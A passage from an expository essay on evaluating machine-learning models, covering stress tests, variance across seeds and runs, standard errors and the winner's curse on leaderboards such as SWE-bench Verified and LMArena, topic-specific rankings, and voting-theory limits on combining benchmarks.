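Zhao and colleagues reply that organisers can publish the parameters but keep some combinations secret for the final test. They also argue that developers can overfit a benchmark even when its parameters are unpublished, and that nobody would notice. Secret combinations would catch a developer who had memorised particular settings, but not one who had trained on surges and lost readings in general and neglected everything else. The second case is closer to what went wrong with the image corruptions, and to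 catch it organisers need to hold back whole kinds of failure.

Windmann and colleagues provide seven kinds of fault for training and test on eight different ones, so a method can improve its score only by applying what it learned to new kinds of fault. However, the eight test faults are public, so the separation depends on developers following the rules.

Zhao and colleagues say that building scenarios at test time should also help with leaked data, because a model may have seen the original series in training but not the altered version. This works for a surge, which changes the correct answer, but less well for a sensor fault, which changes only the input. A model that had memorised the series could ignore the faulty readings and reproduce the true future values from memory.

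Training on stress tests can be legitimate. Dynabench's hate-speech team retrained its model on each round of failures, and the final version scored 94% on HateCheck, a suite of diagnostic tests. The improvement is more believable because HateCheck is separate from the examples collected in those rounds.

### Will larger models make stress tests unnecessary?

Another objection is that these failures are temporary, because models trained on enough data will have seen every kind of storm and negation. Some evidence supports this. RoBERTa, which had more pretraining data than BERT, failed 7.2% of the sentences ending in "but it wasn't", while BERT failed 84.8%. D'Amour and colleagues tested an image model that was much larger than ResNet-50 and pretrained on far more photographs. It classified 55.5% of the pixelated images correctly, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50.

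It is less clear whether size also removes the differences between seeds. In the larger image model, the standard deviation across seeds fell from 2.4 to 0.8 points for pixelation but rose from 0.8 to 1.9 for changed contrast. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with ten seeds at each of five sizes. Models of the same size usually had similar accuracy, but their agreement on individual answers was only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that larger models' predictions became more similar across seeds again late in training, while those of the smallest never did. That is encouraging, but they compared predictions of ordinary text, where we would expect underspecified models to agree anyway.

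Fine-tuning can bring back differences between seeds, even in a large model. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times with different seeds. The results varied more between seeds than between any of the data or training recipes they tried, and the share of answers without the required final line ranged from 3% to 41%. Accuracy on the ordinary test varied too, so this isn't underspecification in the strict sense.

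Large-scale pretraining has not yet solved the problem of faulty sensors in forecasting. In Windmann and colleagues' tests, Chronos-2, a general model pretrained on many series, had the largest worst-case loss of accuracy of any model on two of the four datasets. On the other two, it did no better with clean data than a method that repeats the last value. It was the only general pretrained model in the comparison, so the result may not apply to others.

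Zhao and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that the most important failures are new ones, which no collection of past data contains. They also argue that a good score on past disasters cannot show whether a model learned the mechanism or memorised the event. The claim about new failures is too strong, since a model can learn something useful about the next storm from earlier ones. But even someone who expects larger models to fix these failures needs a way to check whether they have, and average error on ordinary days doesn't provide one.

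### The return of the single score

If organisers combine the results for eight faults at many severities into one robustness score, the score can hide how methods compare at each severity. In the heatwave example, the average error over the three severities is 26.7 for the latest reading and 22 for yesterday's, so yesterday's reading scores better even though it is worse at two of the three severities. An equal average also weights severe heatwaves as if they were as common as mild ones. If nine heatwaves in ten were mild or moderate, the latest reading could be the better choice.

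D'Amour and colleagues found that, among their 100 language models, accuracy on one stress test mostly predicted accuracy on another poorly, except where two tests tested for the same weakness. An average across stress tests can therefore hide a model's particular weaknesses. The study of new image corruptions also warns against relying on aggregate corruption scores.

Windmann and colleagues report each model's error on clean data, its error under the worst fault, and how much that fault increased its error. Reporting all three is better than reporting only the increase, because a model that already does badly on clean data can have a small increase. But a model's worst fault may never occur in a particular factory. The best way to make a model robust depended on the fault. Two methods that train on small disturbances did best where distorted readings caused most of the damage, and training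 on related faults did best on the traffic data, where missing or frozen readings were the main problem.

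## When is a difference in rank more than noise?

A model can lead a ranking, or do badly on a slice, through luck in the choice of test items. SWE-bench Verified is well suited to measuring this luck because its results are public for each task. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company made the benchmark in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and keeping 500. Each task gives an agent a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the agent's fix counts only if it passes tests that the agent can't see. In a February 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard, two entries tied for first with 396 tasks solved (79.2%), and the next solved 394 (78.8%).

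### The standard error of an accuracy

Suppose the 500 tasks are a random draw from a large supply of similar ones, and the agent would solve a share *p* of that supply. Each result is 1 or 0, and its variance (the average squared distance from *p*) is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The variances of independent results add up, so the total over *n* tasks has variance *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the total by *n* to get the accuracy divides the variance by *n*². The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the score and *p*:

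$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an accuracy of 79.2%, this gives:

| Number of tasks | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (the whole test) | 1.8 points | ±3.6 |
| 250 (half of it) | 2.6 points | ±5.0 |
| 50 (one of ten equal slices) | 5.7 points | ±11.3 |
| 25 (half a slice) | 8.1 points | ±15.9 |

Dividing the test into ten equal slices makes each slice's score about 3.2 times (√10) as uncertain as the overall score. To measure every slice as precisely as the overall score is measured now, the organisers would need 5,000 tasks in total.

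Comparing two agents on the same tasks is more precise than these margins suggest, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores. Only the tasks on which the agents disagree affect the difference. If one agent alone solves *b* tasks and the other alone solves *c*, the standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose two entries on a 500-task benchmark get different results on 60 tasks, with 31 solved only by the leader and 29 only by the other entry. The leader is ahead by two tasks, or 0.4 points, and the standard error of that lead is 1.5 points. With that many disagreements, the lead would have to be about 15 tasks, or 3 points, before chance became an unlikely explanation.

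Some of the noise comes from the agent, which may fix a bug on one attempt and fail on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 combinations of model, scaffold and settings ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which is supposed to remove the randomness from a model's choice of words, did not make the scores repeatable.

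They recommend several runs per task, but extra runs remove only part of the error. One agent averaged 63.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. At that accuracy, the formula gives a single run a standard error of 2.2 points, which already includes the variation between runs. Variances add, so differences between runs account for roughly a quarter of the total variance and the choice of tasks for the rest. Averaging ten runs would therefore only reduce the standard error to about 1.9 points. Repeated runs help more when comparing two agents on the same tasks, because much of the error from the choice of tasks then cancels out.

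Adding tasks or runs will not remove an error that affects a whole evaluation. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, between the setups with the most and the least computing resources.

### False findings from searching many slices

Suppose an agent's true success rate is 79.2% on every kind of task. If a developer sorts the results into ten slices of 50, chance alone will typically make the worst slice score about 70% and the best about 88%. The developer could easily spend a month trying to fix a weakness in the worst slice that doesn't exist.

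Testing each slice for significance at the 5% level still produces false alarms when there are many slices. With ten independent slices and no real weakness, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 100 slices, it is about 99%. Testing all 1,125 two-attribute slices in the earlier example would produce about 56 false alarms on average.

The most convincing remedy is to look for weak slices in one half of the data and test them on the other. A slice that looked weak only by luck will usually score normally on the second half. Zeng and colleagues checked the weak branches of their skill tree this way, on held-out questions. But halving a slice of 50 tasks leaves 25, with a standard error of 8.1 points, so a real ten-point weakness might go unconfirmed.

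A developer can also keep all the data and demand stronger evidence from each slice. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of slices, so that each of ten slices faces a 0.5% test. Holm's procedure, which Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, use to compare models, is slightly less strict. It sorts the *K* p-values, each the chance of a result at least that extreme if nothing were wrong, from smallest to largest. It then accepts the *k*-th finding only if

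$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{\alpha}{K-k+1}$$

and stops at the first failure. With α at 5% and ten slices, the first three limits are 0.50%, 0.56% and 0.63%. If the three smallest p-values are 0.10%, 0.54% and 2%, Holm's procedure accepts two findings, whereas the simple division accepts one.

Either correction makes it hard to show that an agent does worse than usual on a small slice. On a slice of 50 tasks, the agent has to score about 16 points below its usual accuracy for the drop to be significant at the 0.5% level, or about 23 points below if the slice is one of 1,125.

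Pooling across slices replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a better estimate. It moves each slice's accuracy *a<sub>k</sub>* towards the overall accuracy *a*, by an amount that depends on how noisy the slice is:

$$\tilde a_k = a + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \mathrm{SE}^2}\,(a_k - a)$$

Here τ is the standard deviation of the slices' true accuracies. The developer can estimate it from how much more the observed scores vary than the standard error predicts. If τ is 5 points and the standard error is 5.7, the fraction is 0.43, so a slice that scored 66% gets an estimate of 73.5%. This adjustment reduces error on average, but it also moves the estimate for a rare and severe failure towards the average. If the suspect slice is patients with untreated collapsed lungs, a hospital should collect more of those cases before it relies on the pooled figure.

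### The winner's curse

First place on a leaderboard goes to the highest of many noisy scores, so the top entry is usually both good and lucky, and its score overstates how well it would do on new tasks. The same problem occurs in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the value of the prize.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two simulated models that solve 50% and 50.5% of tasks in the long run. On tests of 500 tasks, the winner scored 51.5% on average, but its true rate averaged only 50.3%. The worse model won 43% of the time. When the true gap was ten points, the winner's score was barely inflated, because the better model won whether or not it was lucky. The inflation is therefore worst when several good models are close together, as they often are at the top of a leaderboard.

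To estimate the inflation on a real leaderboard, they create many artificial ones from its own results. For SWE-bench Verified, with 173 entries and 500 tasks, the procedure is:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats.
2. Rank all the entries by their scores on the drawn tasks.
3. Take the entry now in first place and subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score on the drawn ones.
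4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because luck matters more in a smaller sample.

In general, with *N* tasks, *m* tasks per draw and *B* draws, the correction for position *k* is

$$\hat b(k) = \sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}\;\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\Big(\hat\tau^{(j)}_{k} - \hat\tau_{k,j}\Big)$$

where the first term in the bracket is the score on draw *j* of the entry that ranks *k*-th there, and the second is the same entry's score on the full test. Drawing fewer than 500 tasks matters because the published gaps between close entries are partly luck themselves. A draw of 500 would treat them as real differences, whereas a smaller draw adds enough noise to blur them.

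The correction lowers the two leaders' scores from 79.2% to 78.3% and the next entry's by 0.6 points, which narrows the gap from 0.4 points to 0.1. With ties shared, the leaders finished first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the next entry in 26.4%. Each leader has an 80% rank interval from first to sixth, meaning that it placed in that range in at least 80% of the draws.

Xu and colleagues group entries into a tier when their rank intervals all share at least one position. With 80% intervals, the top tier has 13 entries, all of whose intervals include sixth place. This doesn't mean that the 13 are equally good. With more cautious 95% intervals, the top tier grows to 24.

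On 14 benchmarks, the method corrected the top score by between 0.09 and 3.86 points. On 12 of them, at least two models shared the top tier.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Correction | Models in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench (requests from real users) | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 0.09 | 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 0.90 | 13 |
| Tau2 Telecom (customer service) | 114 | 7 | 98.3 | 0.18 | 1 |
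| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 3.07 | 5 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 3.86 | 19 |

The largest corrections are on the benchmarks with only 50 tasks. Inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks. But the telecom benchmark has only 114 tasks and still has a single clear leader, so a small test can be enough when the best model is far ahead.

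To check the correction, they ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored the winners on the other half. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the first-place error fell from 2.38 points to 0.73. In a simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, with known true scores, the average overstatement fell from 1.41 points to 0.21. The typical error in a single winner's score fell much less, from 1.97 points to 1.55, because the method removes the average inflation but can't correct for how lucky a particular winner was. The 0.9-point figure is approximate, because other ways of drawing the tasks gave 1.1 to 1.2.

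The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that a claim to a new record needs a lead larger than the estimated inflation. This standard seems too lenient, because a lead of one point is only five tasks, and two equally good agents could easily differ by that much by chance.

### Private variants and selective reporting

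The correction can only account for the entries it includes. If a company tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best result, the leaderboard omits the other versions, so the correction cannot account for the company's selection.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that LMArena (then Chatbot Arena), a leaderboard based on users' votes, let some companies test versions of their models privately and choose which to release. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the months before its Llama 4 release in 2025, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. Several of the team work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but their main experiment is easy to judge on its merits.

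The same model, submitted to a leaderboard twice under different names, received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two copies. A company that published only the higher-rated copy would have gained four places without improving the model.

The gain from luck grows with the number of attempts. The two copies' ratings had margins of error of roughly 20 points either way. If those are 95% margins, the standard error is about 10 points. The best of 27 identical copies would then score about two standard errors, or 20 points, above their average if each got a similar number of votes and no new votes followed.

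Real variants differ in quality, so some of the advantage from choosing the highest-scoring one is genuine. When the team submitted two different versions of a larger model, they scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. If users prefer the second version, releasing it is ordinary product development. Its published score is still too high on average, because the company chose the version for its high score, which is partly due to luck.

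Xu and colleagues list selective reporting as a separate bias that their method does not cover. Keeping the test questions secret doesn't prevent it either, because the inflation comes from choosing the best result. Singh and colleagues propose that organisers publish every submitted score permanently and limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. Publishing every score is more important, because readers could then estimate the inflation however many versions a company tried.

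### Huang's pairwise comparisons

Critics of average scores often argue that different weights would produce a different winner. Huang's sign-flip radius measures how far the weights would have to move for that to happen. Huang also checked whether the data can support a winner at all, by comparing all 45 pairs of the ten highest entries on SWE-bench Verified. Each comparison gave the 12 software projects equal weight and counted one agent as better only if it led by at least two points and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero.

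| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| One agent was better, and the weights did not matter | 5 |
| The conclusion depended on the weights | 1 |
| The data could not settle it | 39 |

These intervals treat each pair as if it were the only comparison. When Huang corrected for making 45 comparisons at once, none of the pairs had a clear winner.

Equal weights changed the estimated order. TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code, which was two tasks behind the leaders, fell from 78.8% to 78.0%, while one of the leaders fell from 79.2% to 76.8%. But their intervals overlapped heavily (69.4% to 84.6% and 69.0% to 83.3%), so the new order was no better supported than the old one. This fits Huang's wider finding that uncertainty left close comparisons unresolved more often than new weights reversed them.

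Part of that result comes from the method. Huang's procedure checks for uncertainty before it checks the weights, so a pair whose order flips still counts as unresolved if the difference is small or noisy. Weighting projects equally also adds noise, because projects with few tasks count as much as projects with many. With equal weights, the leader's interval extends about 7 points either side, twice the margin for its plain accuracy. The result shows that well-supported reversals were rare, which is weaker than showing that the weights hardly matter. Still, critics who say this leaderboard chose the wrong agent will rarely be able to prove it from the same 500 tasks.

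### Who decides what counts as success?

Changing who judges the attempts can also change which model ranks first. AgentRewardBench has 1,302 records of four agents attempting web tasks, and human experts judged whether each attempt succeeded. By their labels, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate at 33.9%, just ahead of GPT-4o at 32.8%. When Huang used labels from GPT-4o-mini, a smaller language model, GPT-4o came first.

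The judge accepted 18% of the attempts that the experts had marked as failures, and overestimated success by 7.9 points on average. An automatic checking program erred in the other direction, rejecting 42% of the successful attempts. The two leading agents had such similar scores that the change of winner isn't surprising. The judge's bias is more troubling than the small gap between them, because having the same judge mark more tasks would reduce the noise in the scores but not the bias.

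OpenAI also found faults in SWE-bench Verified. It audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, and 59.4% had serious faults. Some tests required a function name that wasn't in the bug report, and others checked for features it didn't describe. These roughly 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so an agent that solved every task except these would score about 84%.

Some models pass the faulty tasks anyway, apparently from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning referred to the project's later release notes. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, far more than the gap between the leading entries. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation after its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated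 that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group Epoch AI's results page for the older benchmark, now carries the label "Flawed".

### Ranks on the next task

Neuhof and Benjamini estimate where a model might rank on a task that isn't in the benchmark, which is useful to someone choosing a model for a new kind of work. Within each task, they test every pair of models, apply Holm's correction and count how many models are significantly better or worse than each one. If 2 of 15 models are significantly better than a given model and 5 are significantly worse, its rank interval runs from 3rd to 10th. They then combine the intervals from all the tasks into a range for a new task, leaving out the most extreme ends.

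MMLU tests language models on 57 academic subjects, with at least 100 questions in each. The scores of 15 models differed enough on high-school macroeconomics to separate the models into groups, but on abstract algebra nearly all their uncertainty intervals overlapped, so the ranking for that subject was almost meaningless.

The ranges can also correct a misleading average. On TabArena, which compares 44 methods for predicting from tables of data, one version of the nearest-neighbour method ranked above five other methods by Elo rating. The ranges place all the nearest-neighbour versions at the bottom on nearly every dataset, and a user with a new dataset should expect the same. But the published ranges are narrow partly because they are guaranteed to contain a model's rank on a new task only 45% of the time.

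In simulations, these ranges stayed about the same width as the number of tasks grew. A larger benchmark gives a better estimate of a model's average rank, but if the model is excellent at economics and poor at algebra, its rank in a new subject remains hard to predict.

### When more tasks do not help

Agent leaderboards have a further source of error that more tasks cannot remove, because each model's score depends on its scaffold. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many models through more than one scaffold. They measured reliability, the share of the variation between scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. For ranking models it is

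$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_a}}$$

where σ²<sub>M</sub> is the variance between models, σ²<sub>IM</sub> reflects how far some models suit particular tasks, σ²<sub>MA</sub> how far some suit particular scaffolds, and σ²<sub>e</sub> is the remaining noise. The test has *n<sub>i</sub>* tasks and *n<sub>a</sub>* scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks every unwanted term except the one for scaffolds.

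For example, suppose the four variances are 1, 1, 2 and 3.3. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, reliability is 0.49, and unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.50. Using eight scaffolds with the same 50 tasks would raise it to 0.78.

The real benchmarks behaved similarly. Reliability for ranking models ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, and unlimited extra tasks of the same kind would have raised it by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test with 300 tasks, reliability would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153. These figures are rough because most of the benchmarks used only two scaffolds and none used more than three, which gives very little evidence about how much scaffolds vary.

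Rankings of complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, had a reliability between 0.935 and 0.994. A company that buys the whole system can therefore trust the ranking more than one that plans to put the model into its own scaffold.

This seems to contradict Huang, who found almost no clear winners among the top ten systems on SWE-bench Verified. Both findings can be true because a leaderboard can be very good at separating strong systems from weak ones and still be nearly useless for choosing among the best. If the true scores of all the systems have a standard deviation of 15 points and the standard error is 3, reliability is 225/(225 + 9), or 0.96. Among ten leaders whose true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the same test has a reliability of 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1.

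Hardy and colleagues recommend spreading a fixed number of tasks over more benchmarks. They estimate that using nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general model ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. They also combined the nine benchmarks into one estimate for each model, allowing for its scaffolds, and compared the resulting ranking with those from four outside benchmarks. Agreement, measured by Kendall's tau, averaged 0.79, compared with 0.46 when models were ranked by their plain average score. Three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

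## Does breaking down the score change which language model ranks first?

Breaking down a score can put a different language model first, and LMArena provides a clear example. On this site, which changed its name to Arena in January 2026, a visitor types a prompt, sees replies from two models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both bad". LMArena turns the votes into Elo-style ratings, in which model A's chance of beating model B depends only on the gap between their ratings *R*:

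$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If model A leads model B by 100 points, it should win 64% of the votes that don't end in a tie, whether the prompt asks for a poem or a database query. If A is much better at database queries than at poems, its overall rating falls between the ratings it would earn on each, depending on the mix of prompts visitors send.

### Rankings by topic on LMArena

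In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. They had a language model describe each prompt, clustered the descriptions into 400 groups, and sorted the groups into 53 mid-level topics, correcting some of the sorting by hand. Software and AI topics made up about 30% of the prompts. More than 1,000 prompts were only greetings such as "hi there", yet voters picked a winner in 79% of those cases.

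For each topic, the team ranked the models by the share of votes they won and compared the result with the overall order.

| Topic | Spearman's rho with the overall ranking |
|---|---|
| Applied engineering, home maintenance, servers and storage | above 0.93 |
| Simple queries and quick facts | 0.76 |
| Web front-end programming | 0.70 |
| Data processing and analysis | 0.60 |

None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. Data processing made up too few of the prompts to raise their overall win rates much.

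Some of the variation between topics is sampling error. An average topic has about 2,560 votes, which leaves each model with roughly 70 votes that weren't ties and a standard error of about 6 points. So the topic rankings would differ somewhat from the overall one even if each model were equally good at every topic. The correlations for random sets of prompts of the same size would be a useful baseline. Jung and colleagues repeated the clustering with different settings, and mostly the same prompts ended up in the topics with unusual rankings. But they reused the same votes, so this check can't rule out luck in the voting.

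Luck is a much less likely explanation for the result in mathematics, where a model called minimax-m1 rose from 19th overall to first. It won 138 votes and lost 30, a win rate of 82% with a standard error of 3 points. That was more than eight standard errors above its win rate on other topics, a gap far too large to arise by chance from searching through 53 models and 53 topics. However, the win rate does not adjust for the strength of a model's opponents, so weak opponents could have helped.

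### What voters reward

Minimax-m1 ranked first in mathematics by votes but fourth by accuracy. Jung and colleagues took mathematical questions with a definite answer, had two language models check the replies, and kept the 2,143 pairs of replies on which the checkers agreed. In 23% of the pairs only one reply was correct, and voters chose it 74% of the time. In 67% both were correct, but voters still picked a winner in more than half of those, probably because they preferred one style of explanation. A school looking for a reliable mathematics tutor would therefore need to compare models by their accuracy on mathematical questions rather than by votes.

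Political and historical disputes often have no correct answer to check. The model kimi-k2 fell 16 places on prompts about them, although it had few votes. When one reply took a side and the other set out several views, voters chose the one-sided reply 54% of the time, but with only 81 votes, this is consistent with no preference. A different group of voters could easily have produced a different order.

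### Letting users choose the slices

Jung and colleagues built a tool that recomputes the LMArena ranking for topics the user selects from a tree. Users can remove irrelevant subtopics and give a topic double weight. The ranking updates immediately and shows each model's win rate on every selected topic. Users can also click on a result to see the prompts behind it, so a teacher could check whether the "education" topic contains the kind of question their students would ask. The earlier Dynaboard let users weight qualities such as speed and accuracy rather than kinds of prompt.

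Ten people who had built or evaluated AI systems tried it in 45-minute sessions. Each had to choose the best of ten models for a purpose such as customer service or tutoring. One had considered Claude Opus the best model but found that Gemini Pro did better on the chosen topics. Another saw that Kimi had won every vote in one category but ignored the result because there were so few votes. A participant choosing a model for mathematics teaching disregarded poor results on comparing decimals, reasoning that students could do that themselves.

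These are sensible ways to use a leaderboard, but the study had no comparison group and didn't test whether the chosen models worked better in practice. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that users may choose slices that reflect narrow aims or their organisation's biases. Whichever topics a user chooses, the votes still come from LMArena's visitors, who may want something different from a reply than a teacher does.

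### The benchmark lottery

The choice of tasks can change which model ranks first, even when every task has an answer key. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) recalculated the results of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, using only four tasks at a time. Across the 70 possible combinations, six different models came first. The top three appeared in almost 60 different orders, as did the top five.

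Dehghani and colleagues conclude that a method needs luck before researchers regard it as superior, because it has to suit the tasks the field happened to adopt. They also point out that an average score favours well-rounded models, which doesn't help someone who needs a specialised model.

The six winners are better evidence for this than the 60 orders. Many of the models were minor variants of the same basic design, with a different activation function for example, so their scores were probably close and the order of five of them could easily change. The other 49 of the 55 models never came first under any choice of four tasks, so SuperGLUE was still useful for drawing up a shortlist.

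### Tasks as voters

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) use voting theory to examine whether tasks can be combined in a way that avoids this instability. They treat the models as candidates and each task as a voter who ranks them. A benchmark is ordinal if it combines only the rankings from each task, and cardinal if it averages the scores themselves.

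A theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 applies directly to ordinal benchmarks. With at least three models, no rule for combining the task rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- No single task always determines the overall order.
- If every task ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the tasks order those two, and not on how they rank any other model.
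- The rule produces a consistent ranking for every possible combination of task rankings.

Many ordinal benchmarks, like HELM in 2022, rank models by how often they beat the others across all tasks. This rule violates the condition that the relative ranking of two models should not depend on which other models are included. In a nine-task example from Zhang and Hardt, adding a fourth model, D, changes the overall order of the other three, even though their order on each task stays the same.

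| Number of tasks | Order of three models | Order after D joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

At first, A and B tie with ten wins each. D then loses to B on all nine tasks but beats A on three, so B finishes with 19 wins and A with 16, although A still does better than B on six of the nine tasks.

Ranking each pair of models by which one wins on most tasks would stop D from affecting the order of A and B. But in this example A beats B on six tasks, B beats C on seven, and C beats A on five, so each of the three loses to another by majority and no model comes first.

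An average of scores avoids both problems, because adding a model doesn't change any other model's average. But a task with widely spread scores affects the ranking more than one with bunched scores. Suppose model A scores 90 and 60 on two tasks and model B scores 80 and 68, so A has the higher average, 75 to 74. If the first task has yes-or-no answers and the organisers replaced half its labels with coin flips, the scores on it would shrink to about 70 and 65. A would still be better at that task, but B would have the higher average, 66.5 to 65.

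Zhang and Hardt tested how far such changes could disturb 18 real benchmarks, seven cardinal and eleven ordinal. They measured a benchmark's diversity by how much the order of the models differed between tasks, and its sensitivity by how far the overall ranking could move after changes that left the order on every task intact, such as adding random labels or weaker models. Benchmarks with more diverse tasks were more sensitive, and none had a better trade-off between diversity and sensitivity than the straight line from a benchmark that repeats one task to a benchmark of random rankings.

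This is an empirical finding about existing benchmarks, since Arrow's theorem doesn't predict the size of the effect or cover averages of scores. The sensitivity figures come from a search for the most damaging changes, so they measure the worst case found rather than the typical change in ranking. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that adding more varied tasks will produce a definitive overall winner.

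### Are real benchmarks as disorderly as the theorem allows?

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, reply that a rule need not handle every possible combination of rankings, as the theorem requires, because rankings on real benchmarks follow patterns. Suppose the models are lined up from smallest to largest, and each metric ranks one of them first and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. The largest model might come first on accuracy, the smallest on speed, and one in the middle on some other metric. Economists call such rankings single-peaked, and majority voting on them gives a consistent overall ranking. The order need not be by size, as long as the same order works for every metric.

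The team checked for this pattern in HELM's results on the 57 subjects of MMLU, using different sets of models and metrics. In 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations they tried, or 41%, the rankings were single-peaked in every subject. They also found at least one circular majority in 51 subjects, and in 44 subjects adding a model reversed the order of two others. In high-school world history, for example, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5, but adding Llama 2 reversed their order.

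These counts come from searching for cases, so they don't mean that 51 subjects in 57 are impossible to rank. Some of the cycles also depend on giving equal weight to metrics that few users would consider equally important. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, which beat GPT-3.5, which beat GPT-4. GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two of the three metrics because its replies were slightly faster and shorter (1.00 bytes on average against 1.17), even though GPT-4's accuracy was 25 points higher. The cycle disappears if a user gives accuracy more weight than the other two metrics combined.

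### Equal training before the test

Results also vary between agent benchmarks. The Exgentic project found correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 between six of them. According to Patel and colleagues, the project concluded that current agents are optimised for particular kinds of task and don't generalise robustly. The low correlations could be due to differences between the tests, but also to some developers having prepared their models better for some of the tests.

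In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) prepared every model equally before each test to separate these explanations for ordinary language benchmarks. They used 24 benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, and 61 models from six families, each with at most 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training examples, 1,464 copies in all, and then scored each copy on that benchmark's test questions.

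| Measure | Models as released | After equal training |
|---|---|---|
| Average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Between Natural Questions (open version) and the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Variation explained by one factor | 70% | 86% |

A tau of 0.52 means that two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order, and a tau of 0.76 means about 88%. Equal training removed roughly half of the disagreement. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The last row comes from principal component analysis, which finds the single score that best accounts for all the results. Among the Qwen models alone, that score explained 93% of the variation after training.

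Fine-tuning might have created this agreement by making the models more alike. To check, Zhang and colleagues tested each model before fine-tuning it, measuring how well it predicted ordinary text written in 2025, after the models' release. For base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, the ranking on this test already agreed well with the benchmark ranking after fine-tuning, with an average tau of 0.78. For models that developers had trained to follow instructions, the average tau was only 0.51. The check is therefore less reassuring for these models, which are the kind most people use.

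The range of models is another reason for caution. The largest had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the single underlying score rose with the computing power used in pretraining. Much of the agreement between benchmarks may just reflect large models beating small ones. The range was the same before the equal training, so it can't explain why agreement improved, but it may explain why the final agreement is so high. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks where fine-tuning gave odd results, such as failing to help more than a fifth of the models, and this could have raised the agreement a little.

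The method measures a model's potential, meaning how well it can do after adaptation. That is useful to a hospital that plans to fine-tune a model on its own records, because the model with the highest score today may not be the best one to start from. It is much less useful to someone who will use a model as released. For instance, if equal training removed the Claude models' lead in data processing, an analyst using Claude as released would still benefit from that lead. Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend reporting both kinds of result.

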